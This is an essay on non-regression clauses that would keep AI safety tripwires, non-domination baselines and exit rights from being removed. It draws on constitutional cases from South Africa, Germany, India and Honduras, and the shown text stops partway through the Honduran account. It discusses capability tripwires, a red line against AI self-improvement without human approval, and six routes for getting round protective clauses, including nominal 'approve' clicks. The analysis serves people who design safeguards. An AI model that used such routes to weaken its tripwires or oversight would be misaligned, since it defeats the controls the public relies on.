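# Non-regression clauses: protecting AI safety tripwires, non-domination baselines and exit rights from removal

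## What these clauses protect and how a rule is made hard to remove

A non-regression clause forbids changes that weaken a protection, or makes them harder than changes that strengthen it. Article 226 of Egypt's constitution, for example, bars amendments to the provisions on the re-election of the president and on freedom and equality "unless the amendment brings more guarantees". In Sri Lanka, extending the term of the president or parliament beyond six years requires a referendum as well as a two-thirds vote in parliament, while shortening it requires no referendum. European law has a weaker version called the standstill obligation, a duty not to reduce the existing level of protection significantly unless the authority can justify the reduction on stated grounds.

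These clauses are a special case of entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change than the ordinary rules of the same body. Most entrenchment blocks improvements as well as weakening. Until 1808, for example, the United States Constitution shielded from amendment the clause that kept Congress from restricting the import of slaves, so reformers could not remove it. Full entrenchment locks in a rule's flaws, while a non-regression clause still allows the rule to be improved. This matters in AI safety, where a danger threshold that looked strict one year may look lax the next.

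The drawback is that someone has to judge whether a change raises or lowers the protection, and many changes arguably do both. In 2019 Egypt amended its constitution to lengthen President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's term from four years to six and to let him run for a third consecutive term. The Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy, a research group, suggested that the amendments violated Article 226, but they still passed.

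Non-regression clauses could in principle protect AI safeguards from removal. The three safeguards considered here are tripwires that force a stop when danger appears, baselines that keep anyone from holding unchecked power over others, and the right to leave. They come from separate literatures. No established legal form combines them, and no known constitution, statute, treaty or company charter protects all three with one clause. They are grouped here to compare the problems they raise.

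### Tripwires

A tripwire is a condition fixed in advance, such as a dangerous AI capability, that triggers a required response, such as a pause. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed tripwires among the ways to control a highly capable AI. According to a summary of the book published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he also warned that developers might grow impatient with repeated delays and undermine the tripwires that caused them.

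The policy version of the idea is the "if-then commitment", which Karnofsky (2024) set out for the Carnegie Endowment in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protective measures Y in place, delaying deployment or development if necessary. His worked example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that can meet neither condition should neither deploy nor keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing once tests show that the model is close to having the capability. Because tests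 are imperfect, the commitment can include a buffer, so that the duty begins before the model clearly has the capability.

Later that year Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities as candidates:

- guiding a non-expert to a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- lifting a moderately resourced state's weapons programme to the level of top experts;
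- making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper for a given effect;
- lifting a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services;
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of software vulnerabilities;
- automating, or dramatically accelerating, research on AI itself.

He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion, and he called the result a sketch that further analysis might overturn. The last item resembles a red line that international scientists suggested in 2024. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the red line is that an AI system should be unable to make itself or any other AI more capable unless humans expressly approve the work and help carry it out.

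Karnofsky's rule for selecting tripwires largely explains why they need protection from removal. He leaves out dangers that quick, cheap measures can remove, since developers can simply take those measures at once. The remaining capabilities are therefore ones for which the required response may hurt the developer. Before a tripwire fires, the commitment requires little more than testing. Karnofsky counts this in its favour, because people who think the capability will never arrive can sign alongside people who expect it next year. When the tripwire fires, however, the developer must hold back a model it has already spent money on, perhaps while rivals carry on, and the sceptics who signed never expected to face this. Requiring so little at first makes a tripwire easy to adopt, but it also leaves the signatories' resolve untested until they most want to remove it.

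### Non-domination

The second protection comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy whose leading living exponent is Philip Pettit. On Pettit's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry quotes, people are free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis", whether or not anyone uses that capacity. The standard illustration is a slave whose kindly master mostly leaves him alone, though law and custom would let the master whip him at any time for no reason. Defining freedom as the absence of interference would make this slave fairly free, and freer still as he learned to humour his master, which republicans find absurd. Joseph Priestley made the same complaint about the lightly taxed American colonies in 1769, arguing that a parliament that could compel them to pay one penny could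 also compel them to pay their last.

A non-domination baseline is the minimum of rights and checks that keeps anyone from being subject to another's unchecked power. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a check. On a procedural account, power stops being arbitrary when effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that these constraints must hold up across a wide range of changed circumstances. On a democratic account, the affected people must control the power themselves, directly or indirectly. A protection that the powerful can withdraw at will fails on both accounts. Suppose a company gives its users a right to appeal against automated decisions but can cancel that right at any time. The users can then appeal only as long as the company allows it. Being hard to remove is therefore part of what makes this protection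 a non-domination baseline.

Some critics, going back to William Paley in 1785, hold that non-domination is only an obscure name for security against interference. Pettit answers that a very benevolent master also provides this security but is still a master. The dispute matters little for designing clauses, because someone who cares only about how secure people are against interference still has to ask how easily the powerful could take the protection away.

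In the preprint *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, Rost (2026) applies Pettit's test to an imagined AI system that holds limited governing authority and is far more capable than any human. Rost concludes that even a perfectly benevolent system dominates its citizens if they lack effective means to contest what it does. Rost doubts that better institutional design can fix this, because people who cannot follow the system's reasoning can hardly judge whether it is interfering arbitrarily. Although the case is hypothetical, it shows that a non-regression clause could preserve people's right to contest decisions but not their competence to use it.

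### Exit

An exit right is the right to leave an arrangement, or refuse its decisions, without the consent of those who run it. The standard treatment of the idea is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, a school or a state can withdraw, which he called exit, or try to improve matters by complaining and proposing changes, which he called voice. Hirschman (2008), in *Exit and voice*, stresses that the two are not mutually exclusive. A firm has reason to listen to the complaints of an important customer who could leave. Voice is harder to use without the option of exit. Complaining takes time, usually requires many people to organise, and exposes them to reprisals.

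The right to exit defends other protections, mostly because members can threaten to use it. One reason to guard it early is that once it is gone, members can no longer threaten to leave over a lowered safety standard, a cancelled right of appeal, or the loss of exit itself.

Hirschman also saw drawbacks to leaving. When the parents best placed to demand reform move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the people who might have saved them, and autocrats have long pushed critics abroad to remove similar pressure for reform. Leaving also requires somewhere to go. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) makes this point about AI services. A user builds up months of conversations and corrections with one firm's system and cannot take them to a competitor, so Stanger wants that context to be portable, as a phone number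 is between carriers. Her opinion essay also argues for a large reform programme, but this narrow point seems right. If leaving means abandoning the accumulated work, the provider controls how hard it is to leave, and a clause that preserves the legal right to leave but lets the provider keep making it harder protects very little.

### Binding oneself in advance

All three cases rest on a general argument about precommitment, which means deliberately restricting one's own later choices. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) uses the sailor who orders his crew to tie him to the mast as the model of someone rational enough to foresee that he will not stay rational. In Pettit's more domestic example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Because Bob holds the keys, Andrea can't act on a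 craving immediately, and the delay should outlast it. She can still have the keys back if she goes on wanting them for a day, and since Bob answers to her, Pettit does not count his power over her as arbitrary.

Stephen Holmes added in a 1988 essay on precommitment and democracy that binding rules often create abilities as well as limit them, just as rules of grammar make it possible to say things. A parliament with a fixed voting procedure, for example, can settle more questions than a crowd can.

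Elster later conceded, in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), that constitution-makers frequently bind other people, such as opponents and later generations, which weakens much of the comparison with Ulysses tied to the mast. A company's promise about its own conduct, such as Anthropic's commitment to pause, looks closer to the original story, except that the company can still release itself. Precommitment works to the extent that the party who will be tempted lacks the power to undo the commitment, and the means of entrenchment differ mainly in whom they give that power to.

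### The means of entrenchment

Drafters often use these means. The political scientist Michael Hein compiled a dataset of 860 written national constitutions from 1776 to the end of 2015. About four in five of those in force at the end of 2015 contain at least one clause that makes some amendments harder than the rest, or impossible. In Europe and post-socialist Central Asia, 16 of 57 constitutions ban certain amendments, 19 make certain amendments harder, and three do both. Hein sorts clauses by whether they ban or hinder change and by when they apply, so his figures don't show how many work in one direction only. They also don't measure how often the clauses succeed.

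The most familiar way to make a rule hard to remove is to require a supermajority, a share of votes above one half. William Penn's 1701 charter for Pennsylvania required the consent of the governor and six-sevenths of the assembly for any change. A supermajority requirement gives a veto to any large enough minority of the members sitting at the time.

Requiring two successive votes with an election between them gives the public a say. Maryland's constitution of 1776 required the assembly to pass an amending bill, publish it at least three months before an election, and leave it to the newly elected assembly to confirm. Voters could use the election to vote out the members who had proposed the change. In a referendum, voters decide on the change directly. Australia requires a majority of voters nationwide and also a majority in most of the states, so that the populous states cannot carry a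 change alone.

Maryland's drafters made provisions about the Eastern Shore harder to change than others, requiring the votes of two-thirds of all members in each chamber. This was an early case of tiered amendment rules, which make some parts of a document harder to change than others. A delegate from the Eastern Shore had proposed the requirement, which gave his region close to a veto.

The German Empire's 1871 constitution made that kind of veto explicit by barring any change to a member state's special rights without that state's consent. North Macedonia adopted a similar rule in 2001, under which amendments on local self-government need two-thirds of all representatives, including a majority of those who belong to the country's minority communities. Requiring the protected group's consent is the only device that lets the people who would suffer from a removal block it, and it seems the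 natural fit for a non-domination baseline. It fits tripwires badly because they protect the public at large, which has no separate representatives to give or refuse consent.

A delay makes people wait to change a rule but doesn't take away their power to change it. The Greek constitution of 1975 forbids any amendment within five years of the last revision. Software-based organisations use a timelock, which automatically enforces a delay between the approval of a change and its taking effect. Delay works well against passing temptations, like Andrea's, but less well against an interest that will be just as strong in five years.

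The strictest form is the outright ban, or unamendable clause, a constitutional provision that no amendment may lawfully change. Norway has the oldest one still in force. Since 1814, its constitution has ruled out amendments that would alter its "spirit". In 1884, after a decade of quarrels with monarchists, French republicans added a constitutional ban on ending the republic, and the present French constitution still has it.

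These devices work only if somebody outside the body that wants the change can declare it void and enforce that ruling. Romania's constitutional court must examine every proposed amendment. In 2009 the Czech constitutional court struck down a constitutional act that parliament had passed to hold a single early election. Private bodies often lack any equivalent. Stanger gives the example of the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up in 2020 to review its decisions on users' posts, with funding that eventually passed $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. She argues that when a firm sets up a body to supervise it, the firm still controls that body's remit and lifespan.

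### Ways round a clause

Someone who wants to be rid of a guarded protection has six routes.

- Amend it, by meeting the clause's own requirement. This is lawful, and sometimes easier than the drafters expected.
- Amend the amendment rule first and the protection afterwards, which makes a two-step removal. New Zealand's Electoral Act demands three-quarters of the House of Representatives, or a referendum, for changes to matters such as the voting age and the secret ballot. The section that contains this demand does not protect itself, so a simple majority could repeal it and then change the rest by simple majority too.
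- Change who votes, by enlarging the voting body, altering how its members get their seats, or redefining who qualifies.
- Change who judges, by adding judges, replacing them, or moving the question to a friendlier forum.
- Reinterpret the clause, so that the words stay and the duty shrinks.
- Ignore it, and rely on nobody being able or willing to object. The parliament of Queensland has disregarded entrenched requirements when amending its state constitution.

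Portugal took the two-step route. Its 1976 constitution listed 15 principles that amendments had to respect, including the collectivisation of the main means of production. After the country joined the European Communities in 1986, its politicians found the list restrictive and changed it by ordinary constitutional amendment, replacing collectivisation with the coexistence of public, private and cooperative ownership. A clause can block this route by also forbidding changes to itself. Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution forbids amendments that eliminate or diminish the rights it lists, and forbids any alteration of that prohibition.

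Reinterpretation is a particular concern for AI rules because so many of their key terms are vague. Karnofsky complains that the company frameworks of 2024 used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which leave it unclear what test would show that a model had crossed the line. He proposes a "limit eval", the hardest test that evaluators could in principle run, such as having a model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A company that had named such a test in advance would find it harder to explain away a result. The red line on self-improving AI has the same weakness because it depends on human approval, and *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A developer could let a person click "approve" on work that nobody has understood and claim to have kept the rule.

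A clause is only as hard to remove as the easiest of these routes allows. Raising a threshold from two-thirds to nine-tenths adds no protection if the judges can be bribed. Drafters tend to focus on the first route because it is the one they write into the text, which gives an opponent good reason to try the other five.

### The Cape franchise

South Africa tried nearly all of them in turn. When the Union of South Africa was formed in 1910, the Cape Province, unlike the other provinces, had a franchise with a property test and no colour bar. Section 35 of the South Africa Act 1909, the Union's constitution, forbade Parliament to disqualify Cape voters on grounds of race alone unless both houses sat together and two-thirds of their total membership agreed at the third reading. Section 152 placed the same requirement on changes to section 35 and to itself, so Parliament could not first repeal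 the protection by an ordinary majority and then disqualify the voters.

The first breach was lawful. In 1936 a joint sitting voted 169 to 11 to take the Cape's Black African voters off the common roll. The clause worked as drafted but did not protect them, because more than two-thirds of the representatives, chosen by an overwhelmingly white electorate, wanted the change.

The remaining target was the voters whom the law classed as Coloured, mostly people of mixed descent. In 1951 the National Party government, which lacked a two-thirds majority, passed the Separate Representation of Voters Act by simple majorities in each house sitting separately. It argued that a sovereign parliament need not follow the old procedure. In *Harris v Minister of the Interior* (1952) the Appellate Division, then the highest court, unanimously held the Act void. The judges reasoned that, for this purpose, Parliament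 meant the two houses sitting together and voting by two-thirds, so a bill passed with less was not an Act of Parliament. The government then passed a law that made Parliament itself a "High Court" with power to overrule the Appellate Division. The judges struck that down too, because they held that this body was still the legislature and not a court.

Attempts to win a joint sitting honestly failed in 1953 and 1954 because the National Party could not reach the required two-thirds majority. The House of Assembly had 159 members and the Senate 48, so two-thirds of the combined membership was 138. The party had won 94 Assembly seats in the 1953 election and needed the votes of 44 of the 48 senators, but the opposition held far more than four Senate seats.

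But the composition of the Senate had no special protection. In 1955 Parliament passed the Senate Act by ordinary majorities. It enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and replaced proportional election in the provinces with a method that let the majority party take all of a province's seats. The National Party then held 77 of the 89 seats. A joint sitting now had 248 members, so a two-thirds majority required 166 votes, and the government could count on 171 (94 plus its 77 senators). Another Act that year required eleven judges to sit in constitutional cases, and the government appointed the extra judges. In 1956 a joint sitting removed the Coloured voters from the common roll with the required two-thirds. The enlarged court upheld what Parliament had done by ten to one in *Collins v Minister of the Interior* (1957), with Oliver Schreiner dissenting.

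A higher threshold would have changed little. The government's opponents had 77 votes in the enlarged joint sitting, 65 from the Assembly and 12 from the Senate. If the drafters of 1909 had required three-quarters instead of two-thirds, the government would have needed a joint sitting of 308, which meant adding a further 60 seats to the Senate and filling them all with its own supporters. That would have looked even worse than what it did, but an ordinary majority could still have passed it. It would have been much harder for the government to get around a rule that protected the make-up of the Senate with the same two-thirds requirement, or one that made the change depend on the consent of the Coloured voters themselves.

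## Germany and India: protections that no amendment may remove

The Cape franchise fell because the government needed only a two-thirds vote to remove it, however it obtained the votes. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, forbids some amendments no matter how large the majority. India's constitution contains no such ban, but its Supreme Court created one in 1973. Judges in both countries have been independent enough to rule against their governments on these questions, so the two cases give a fair idea of what an unamendable clause can do when courts function properly.

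### What Article 79(3) protects

Amending the Basic Law takes two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit. Even with those majorities, Article 79(3) prohibits amendments that affect the division of the federation into states, the states' participation in legislation, or "the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20" (official translation of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*). Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable and binds every branch of government to the basic rights. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which all authority comes from the people and the government must obey the law.

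The drafters were reacting to the collapse of the Weimar constitution of 1919. Most Weimar lawyers believed that a two-thirds majority could change anything in it. In March 1933 the Reichstag used that power to pass the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The government had already arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and only the Social Democrats voted against the act. *Resilience lite* (Böckenförde 2024) describes the Basic Law as an attempt to answer how the Nazis could have dismantled a constitution that looked so advanced on paper. No clause can stop an armed coup, and the Federal Constitutional Court later described the purpose of Article 79(3) more modestly, as preventing anyone from abolishing the constitutional order by formally legal means or using an amendment to legalise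 a totalitarian regime afterwards.

The clause protects principles and leaves the wording of individual articles open to change. Parliament may rewrite the articles on the secrecy of the post, the privacy of the home or asylum, as long as dignity and the rule of law survive. The clause also requires the country to have states but doesn't protect any particular one, and in 1952 three of them merged into Baden-Württemberg. This flexibility has probably helped the clause to last. Parliament has amended the Basic Law more than sixty times without needing to remove Article 79(3), whereas Portugal's politicians had to rewrite their list of protections, which committed the country to a particular economic policy. But someone has to decide when a change to a right also breaches the principle behind it.

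### Wiretapping, bugged homes and the Lisbon Treaty

In 1968, as part of a package of emergency laws, parliament amended Article 10, which protects the secrecy of letters and telephone calls. *Klass and Others v. Germany*, a later European Court of Human Rights case, reproduces the new text. If surveillance served to protect the state or the democratic order, a statute could now allow the authorities never to tell its target, and could replace the courts with review by bodies that parliament appointed. The state government of Hesse and several judges and lawyers from Mannheim challenged the amendment. Hesse argued that it violated human dignity, the right to go to court and the separation of powers.

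The Federal Constitutional Court (1970) upheld the amendment by five votes to three. The majority held that an amendment does not affect a principle if it respects the principle in general and modifies it only for a special situation, for evidently sound reasons. The court read the amendment as requiring the authorities to inform people once doing so no longer endangered the purpose of the surveillance, and as requiring a reviewing body that was independent and as effective as a court. As *Klass and Others v. Germany* records, it therefore voided the surveillance statute's ban on notification where telling people would do no harm. But the amendment stood, and people under this kind of surveillance lost their ordinary recourse to the courts.

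The three dissenting judges, Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970), held the amendment void. According to the German weekly Jungle World, they were the first judges of the court to use their new right to publish a dissent. The majority had read the amendment as judges often read an ambiguous statute, choosing the meaning that fits the constitution. The dissenters objected that the amendment's own validity was in question, and that its words plainly allowed the state to keep people uninformed permanently. They also thought Article 79(3) should protect founding principles against gradual decay as well as abolition. The dissenters seem to have had the better argument about the text. Almost any government that wants to curtail a right can claim a special situation and sound reasons.

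The same pattern recurred with the bugging of homes. A 1998 amendment to Article 13 let prosecutors, with an order from a panel of judges, bug the homes of people suspected of particularly serious crimes. The people who challenged it included a former justice minister, Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, and a former interior minister, Gerhart Baum. The Federal Constitutional Court (2004) held that the amendment was valid but that the rules in the Code of Criminal Procedure did not fully respect human dignity. If the microphones pick up matters from the core of private life, the police must stop listening, delete the recording and make no use of what they heard. The court gave parliament until mid-2005 to fix the code. Two judges, Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, dissented because they thought the amendment itself violated Article 79(3).

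The 2009 case concerned the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the European Union more powers and extended majority voting among its members. The conservative Bundestag member Peter Gauweiler, the Left party's parliamentary group and others challenged Germany's approval of the treaty, a matching amendment to the Basic Law and a statute on parliament's role in European decisions. The court upheld the approval and the amendment. It found the statute partly unconstitutional because the Bundestag and Bundesrat had too little say under it, and Germany could ratify the treaty only after parliament had passed a stronger statute.

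The judgment also used Article 79(3) to limit European integration. Germany had to keep substantial freedom to decide matters such as criminal law, the use of force, taxes and spending, and education. Joining a European federal state would exceed the powers of any parliament and require the people to adopt a new constitution. Garlicki and Roznai (2019), introducing a journal issue on unamendable clauses in Europe, consider such rulings less relevant to ordinary amendments, because national courts treat the European treaties as ranking below the constitution.

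In each case the court upheld the amendment but rejected part of the ordinary legislation that went with it. The court has never voided an amendment under Article 79(3). It has mainly used the clause to read amendments narrowly, which secured protections such as later notification and the deletion of recordings. Even so, people in Germany had less protection against surveillance after the 1968 and 1998 amendments than before. If Article 79(3) were a non-regression clause for individual rights, both amendments would probably have failed.

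### Whether the clause protects itself

Article 79(3) doesn't list itself among the things that parliament may not change. Read literally, it lets parliament repeal the article first and then amend the principles it protected. Most German constitutional lawyers reject this reading. They argue that the Basic Law gives parliament its power to amend, and that parliament cannot use a delegated power to remove the limits on it. The drafters had the Enabling Act in mind and can hardly have meant to write a clause that one extra vote could remove. Nobody has tried to repeal the article, so the argument remains untested. A sentence protecting the article itself, like the one in Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution, would have settled the question.

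Article 146 does provide a lawful way to replace the Basic Law, which will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. In the Lisbon judgment, the court left open whether the principles in Article 79(3) would bind even those who write that constitution.

### The rules about the court itself

A ban on amendments depends on the judges who enforce it, and for 75 years the Basic Law said little about them. It required each chamber to elect half of the judges and barred judges from sitting in parliament or government. An ordinary statute fixed nearly everything else, including the number of judges and their terms, and a simple majority could change it. Karpenstein, giving evidence to the Bundestag for the German Bar Association, noted that writers had pointed out the danger of leaving these rules to a simple majority as early as the 1960s.

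In *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court*, Hamenstädt retells a 2019 story by Maximilian Steinbeis about how a government might exploit the gap. Days after taking office, a new chancellor adds a third senate, or panel, to the court's existing two. The government fills it with its own candidates and gives it every case about the government's actions. Nobody breaks the law or touches Article 79(3). The method resembles the enlargement of the South African Senate in 1955, but it adds judges instead of legislators.

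Poland's government had weakened its constitutional tribunal through measures that were at least formally lawful, and the far-right Alternative for Germany was rising in the polls. In response, Germany's governing parties and the conservative opposition proposed moving the main rules governing the Federal Constitutional Court into the Basic Law (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)*, 2024). The court supported the idea (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2024). The Bundestag passed the amendment by 600 votes to 69 on 19 December 2024, and the Bundesrat agreed the next day.

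Articles 93 and 94 now fix the number of senates at two, with eight judges in each, which rules out Steinbeis's third senate. Judges serve a single twelve-year term and retire at 68, so they have no reason to please politicians in the hope of re-election. They stay in office until a successor arrives, which stops a chamber from emptying the court by electing nobody. The amendment also guarantees the court's independence, its control over its own rules of procedure and the binding force of its decisions, but a two-thirds majority can still change any of these provisions.

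The amendment left out the rule that judges need a two-thirds majority to be elected, which forces parties to agree on candidates with broad support. That rule remains in the ordinary statute, so a simple majority could abolish it and then elect judges on its own. The omission was deliberate. According to Michael Eichberger, a former judge of the court whom Böckenförde cites, the fear was that a party with more than a third of the seats could block every election, and that a constitutional two-thirds rule would leave the majority no way around this. Eichberger thought the fear justified only if parliament refused to create another way to break a deadlock. Parliament did create one, which lets the other chamber elect a successor if the first fails to do so within three months of receiving the court's own nominations. The Basic Law permits this fallback, but the fallback itself is also in the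 ordinary statute.

Parliament also rejected a proposal from the states' justice ministers to require the Bundesrat's consent for any change to that statute. Böckenförde thinks the federal parties were unwilling to give the states more influence, even if that left the court less protected. A future majority therefore keeps considerable control over the court's procedure. A government would still need years to capture the bench, because it would have to wait for the judges' terms to end.

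Events in 2025 justified both the haste and the concern about deadlock. After the election of 23 February, the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens together held 413 of the 630 seats in parliament, seven short of two-thirds. In July the Bundestag called off a vote on three new judges because many Christian Democrats would not support a Social Democratic nominee, Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf. The Bundestag filled the seats in September, after she had withdrawn.

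In March, the outgoing Bundestag, where the old two-thirds majority still existed, met again to amend the Basic Law's limits on government borrowing. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2025) refused to halt the amendment by interim order. The law firm Noerr reported in *Federal Constitutional Court dismisses summary motions against resolution by 20th Bundestag* that the court had yet to decide whether the procedure had infringed the rights of one member, Joana Cotar. Article 79(3) limits the content of amendments but doesn't prevent a parliament from using a majority that voters have just taken away.

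### India's basic structure

Article 368 lets India's Parliament amend the constitution with the support of two-thirds of those voting in each house, if they are also a majority of all its members. Some changes also need the agreement of half the state legislatures. The text exempts no provision from amendment. In a 1965 lecture at Banaras Hindu University, the German scholar Dietrich Conrad questioned whether the power to amend was really unlimited. With Weimar in mind, he asked whether Parliament could lawfully abolish the protection of life and liberty, or split the country in two. Indian lawyers took up his argument in court.

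The decisive case began when Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, challenged a land reform law. By the time the Supreme Court heard it, Parliament had passed amendments asserting its power to change any part of the constitution and shielding some economic laws from challenge in court. In April 1973 the judges ruled by seven to six that Parliament could amend every article, including those on fundamental rights, but could not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". They upheld most of Parliament's changes but struck down a provision that stopped courts from checking whether a law served the economic aims it claimed. The majority judges listed different elements of the basic structure, and later courts have added more.

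The government responded immediately by passing over three senior judges from the majority to make A. N. Ray, who had dissented, Chief Justice. In 1975, during the state of emergency that Indira Gandhi's government had declared, Ray assembled another bench of thirteen judges to reconsider the ruling, but dissolved it after two days of argument. Parliament then tried to remove the doctrine through the Forty-second Amendment of 1976, which declared that Parliament's power to amend had no limit and that no court could question an amendment.

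The Supreme Court struck down both declarations in *Minerva Mills* (1980). It reasoned that Parliament had a limited power to amend the constitution and could not use it to make that power unlimited. The limits on amendment were therefore part of the basic structure too. The ruling settled for India a question that remains untested in Germany, and it blocked a two-step removal that Parliament had already begun.

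In 2015 the court used the doctrine to protect the way judges were chosen. Since the 1990s a group of its most senior judges, the collegium, had effectively selected new judges under a system the court itself had derived from the constitution. The Ninety-ninth Amendment replaced the collegium with a commission of three judges, the law minister and two eminent outsiders, any two of whom could veto a candidate. The lower house had approved the amendment by 367 votes to none, and more than half of the state legislatures had ratified it. The court struck it down by four to one, which restored the collegium. It held that the commission would end the judges' primacy in appointments and so endanger their independence.

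Indian judges also let many contested amendments stand. In 2022 they upheld, by three to two, a quota in jobs and education for poorer people outside the groups that already had quotas. In August 2025 the government introduced a bill to remove ministers who spend thirty days in detention, and opponents immediately claimed it violated the basic structure. The doctrine's vagueness encourages such claims, since nobody can know what it covers until the judges rule.

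### Who has the last word

Garlicki and Roznai point out that when judges can strike down constitutional amendments, elected representatives no longer have the last word. This undermines the usual defence of judicial review, which is that representatives can answer a ruling by amending the constitution. They consider the problem greatest where judges rely on a general idea such as basic structure. A written clause at least shows that the constitution's drafters wanted some rules to rank above others.

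One reply is that a parliament amending the constitution is using a power the constitution gave it. Preuss (2011), in *The Implications of "Eternity Clauses"*, argues that an unlimited power of amendment could endanger the constitution itself. A temporary two-thirds majority that abolished elections would take the power to decide away from every later majority. If judges block the amendment, voters can decide again later, and the people can still adopt a new constitution. On this view, the court's veto protects democratic choice over time, even though it overrules the current majority.

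The reply works well for *Minerva Mills*, where Parliament had tried to free itself from all legal limits, but it is much weaker for the 2015 judgment. Many democracies give politicians a large part in choosing judges, and in Germany the two chambers elect the whole constitutional court. The Indian judges had a direct interest in the outcome, and the vote in Parliament had been nearly unanimous. A written clause that listed judicial independence but not who appoints judges would have made the ruling harder to justify.

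Judges do not always prevail, either. In 2019 the Slovak Constitutional Court became the first in Europe to void an amendment for violating unwritten principles, in a case about security checks on judges. The following year the Slovak parliament amended the constitution to bar the court from reviewing constitutional laws, succeeding where the Indian Parliament's 1976 attempt had failed.

### What the ban achieves with an independent court

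India's judges stopped a government from placing itself above the courts, which is strong evidence that a ban on certain amendments can work against an open attack. Germany's record is harder to interpret. Its court has voided no amendment, but nobody can count the amendments that politicians never proposed because they expected to lose. Garlicki and Roznai doubt that such bans help against a series of small changes, each tolerable on its own, that together erode democracy. They also fail once the government controls the judges.

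For AI safeguards, a ban of this kind suits a non-domination baseline better than a tripwire. A right to have an independent body review what powerful institutions do can be stated as a principle, and a court can recognise when it has been abolished. The 1970 judgment suggests that such a clause should also say whether a body other than a court may carry out the review. A tripwire depends on details, such as the test result that triggers a pause and the length of the pause. If a clause protected only the principle of pausing, a majority could weaken the test for reasons a court would accept. Freezing the test itself would lock in its flaws, so the details need a non-regression clause, which neither Article 79(3) nor the basic structure doctrine provides.

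## Honduras and El Salvador: how fixed presidential term limits were removed

Germany's Article 79(3) protects broad principles from amendment. Honduras and El Salvador gave the same protection to a precise rule, the limit on how long one person may be president. Both limits have since lost their force, in each case after legislators replaced the judges who would have had to enforce them.

### Why drafters put term limits beyond amendment

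A president directs the army and the police, fills public offices and controls much of the state's spending. A president who can run for re-election indefinitely can use those powers to win the next election, and the people he harms can't count on him ever leaving office. A term limit sets a date after which he loses these powers and a successor can investigate him. Term limits are therefore part of a non-domination baseline, although they don't stop a governing party from replacing one loyal president with another.

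In a 2021 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights similarly reasoned that a leader who stays in power for a long time makes it harder for other groups to compete in fair elections. This summary of the opinion comes from *Demanda de Inconstitucionalidad* (2025), Ortiz Menjívar and Menjívar Herrera's lawsuit against the 2025 amendment that allowed unlimited re-election in El Salvador.

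According to *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making* (Suteu, 2017), drafters who have just come through a war or a dictatorship often make presidential term limits unamendable to protect a hard-won political deal. El Salvador's drafters also had a local precedent to worry about, which *From Term Limits to No Limits* (Olmedo, 2025) recounts. The constitution of 1886 banned consecutive terms and made the ban unamendable. A new constitution replaced it in 1939, under the dictator Maximiliano Hernández Martínez. It kept the ban but let the legislature extend his term "on this one occasion only". In 1944 he amended it to allow himself another term, but his regime collapsed that year.

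### Honduras: a penalty for proposing change

Article 239 of the Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to one four-year term in their lifetime. Anyone who broke this rule, proposed changing it, or supported someone who did either would immediately lose any public office they held and could not hold another for ten years. Under Article 42, people who promoted re-election lost their citizenship, and the penal code added five to ten years in prison. Article 374 made the ban unamendable and, unlike Germany's clause, also forbade changes to itself, so the text did not allow legislators to repeal Article 374 first and then the ban.

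These rules first mattered in the crisis over President Manuel Zelaya, who took office in 2006. By 2009 he was promoting a national vote on whether to call an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents said he wanted to remove the term limit, which he never admitted. He went ahead with the vote although the courts had ruled it illegal, and on 28 June 2009 soldiers put him on a plane to Costa Rica. Congress declared its own president, Roberto Micheletti, head of state.

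Congress had no written power to remove a president, so its supporters relied on Article 239 and argued that Zelaya had forfeited his office by advocating re-election. The article doesn't specify who decides whether someone has broken it, and Zelaya's opponents decided this themselves. Landau (2015), who had advised the country's truth commission, concludes in *Honduras* that Zelaya, Congress and the military all violated the constitution. The commission recommended in 2011 that Honduras remove its unamendable clauses, because they seemed to leave no lawful way to replace the constitution.

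In late 2012 Congress removed four of the five judges of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber after they had voted to strike down a police law. It had no written power to do this either. Juan Orlando Hernández of the National Party led Congress at the time and became president in 2014. Fifteen legislators, nearly all from his party, then challenged the penalties for promoting re-election. Rafael Callejas, a former president from the same party, challenged the ban on re-election itself.

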